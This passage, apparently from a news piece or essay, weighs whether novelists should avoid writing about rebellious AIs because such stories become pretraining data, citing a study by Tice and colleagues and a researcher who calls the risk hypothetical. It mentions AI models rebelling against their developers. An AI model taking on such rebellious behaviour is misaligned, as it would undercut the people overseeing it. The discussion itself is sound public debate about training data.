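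Authors could also change nothing, which is probably the best choice for most of them. One novel would have made up about one four-millionth of the text that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining, and leaving it unwritten would deprive human readers of its warning. Companies choose the training text and can add examples of AIs behaving well without asking novelists to change their stories. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who takes the problem seriously, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical". An author could reasonably reconsider if a large model trained with the novels about rebellious AIs behaved worse than an otherwise identical model trained without them.
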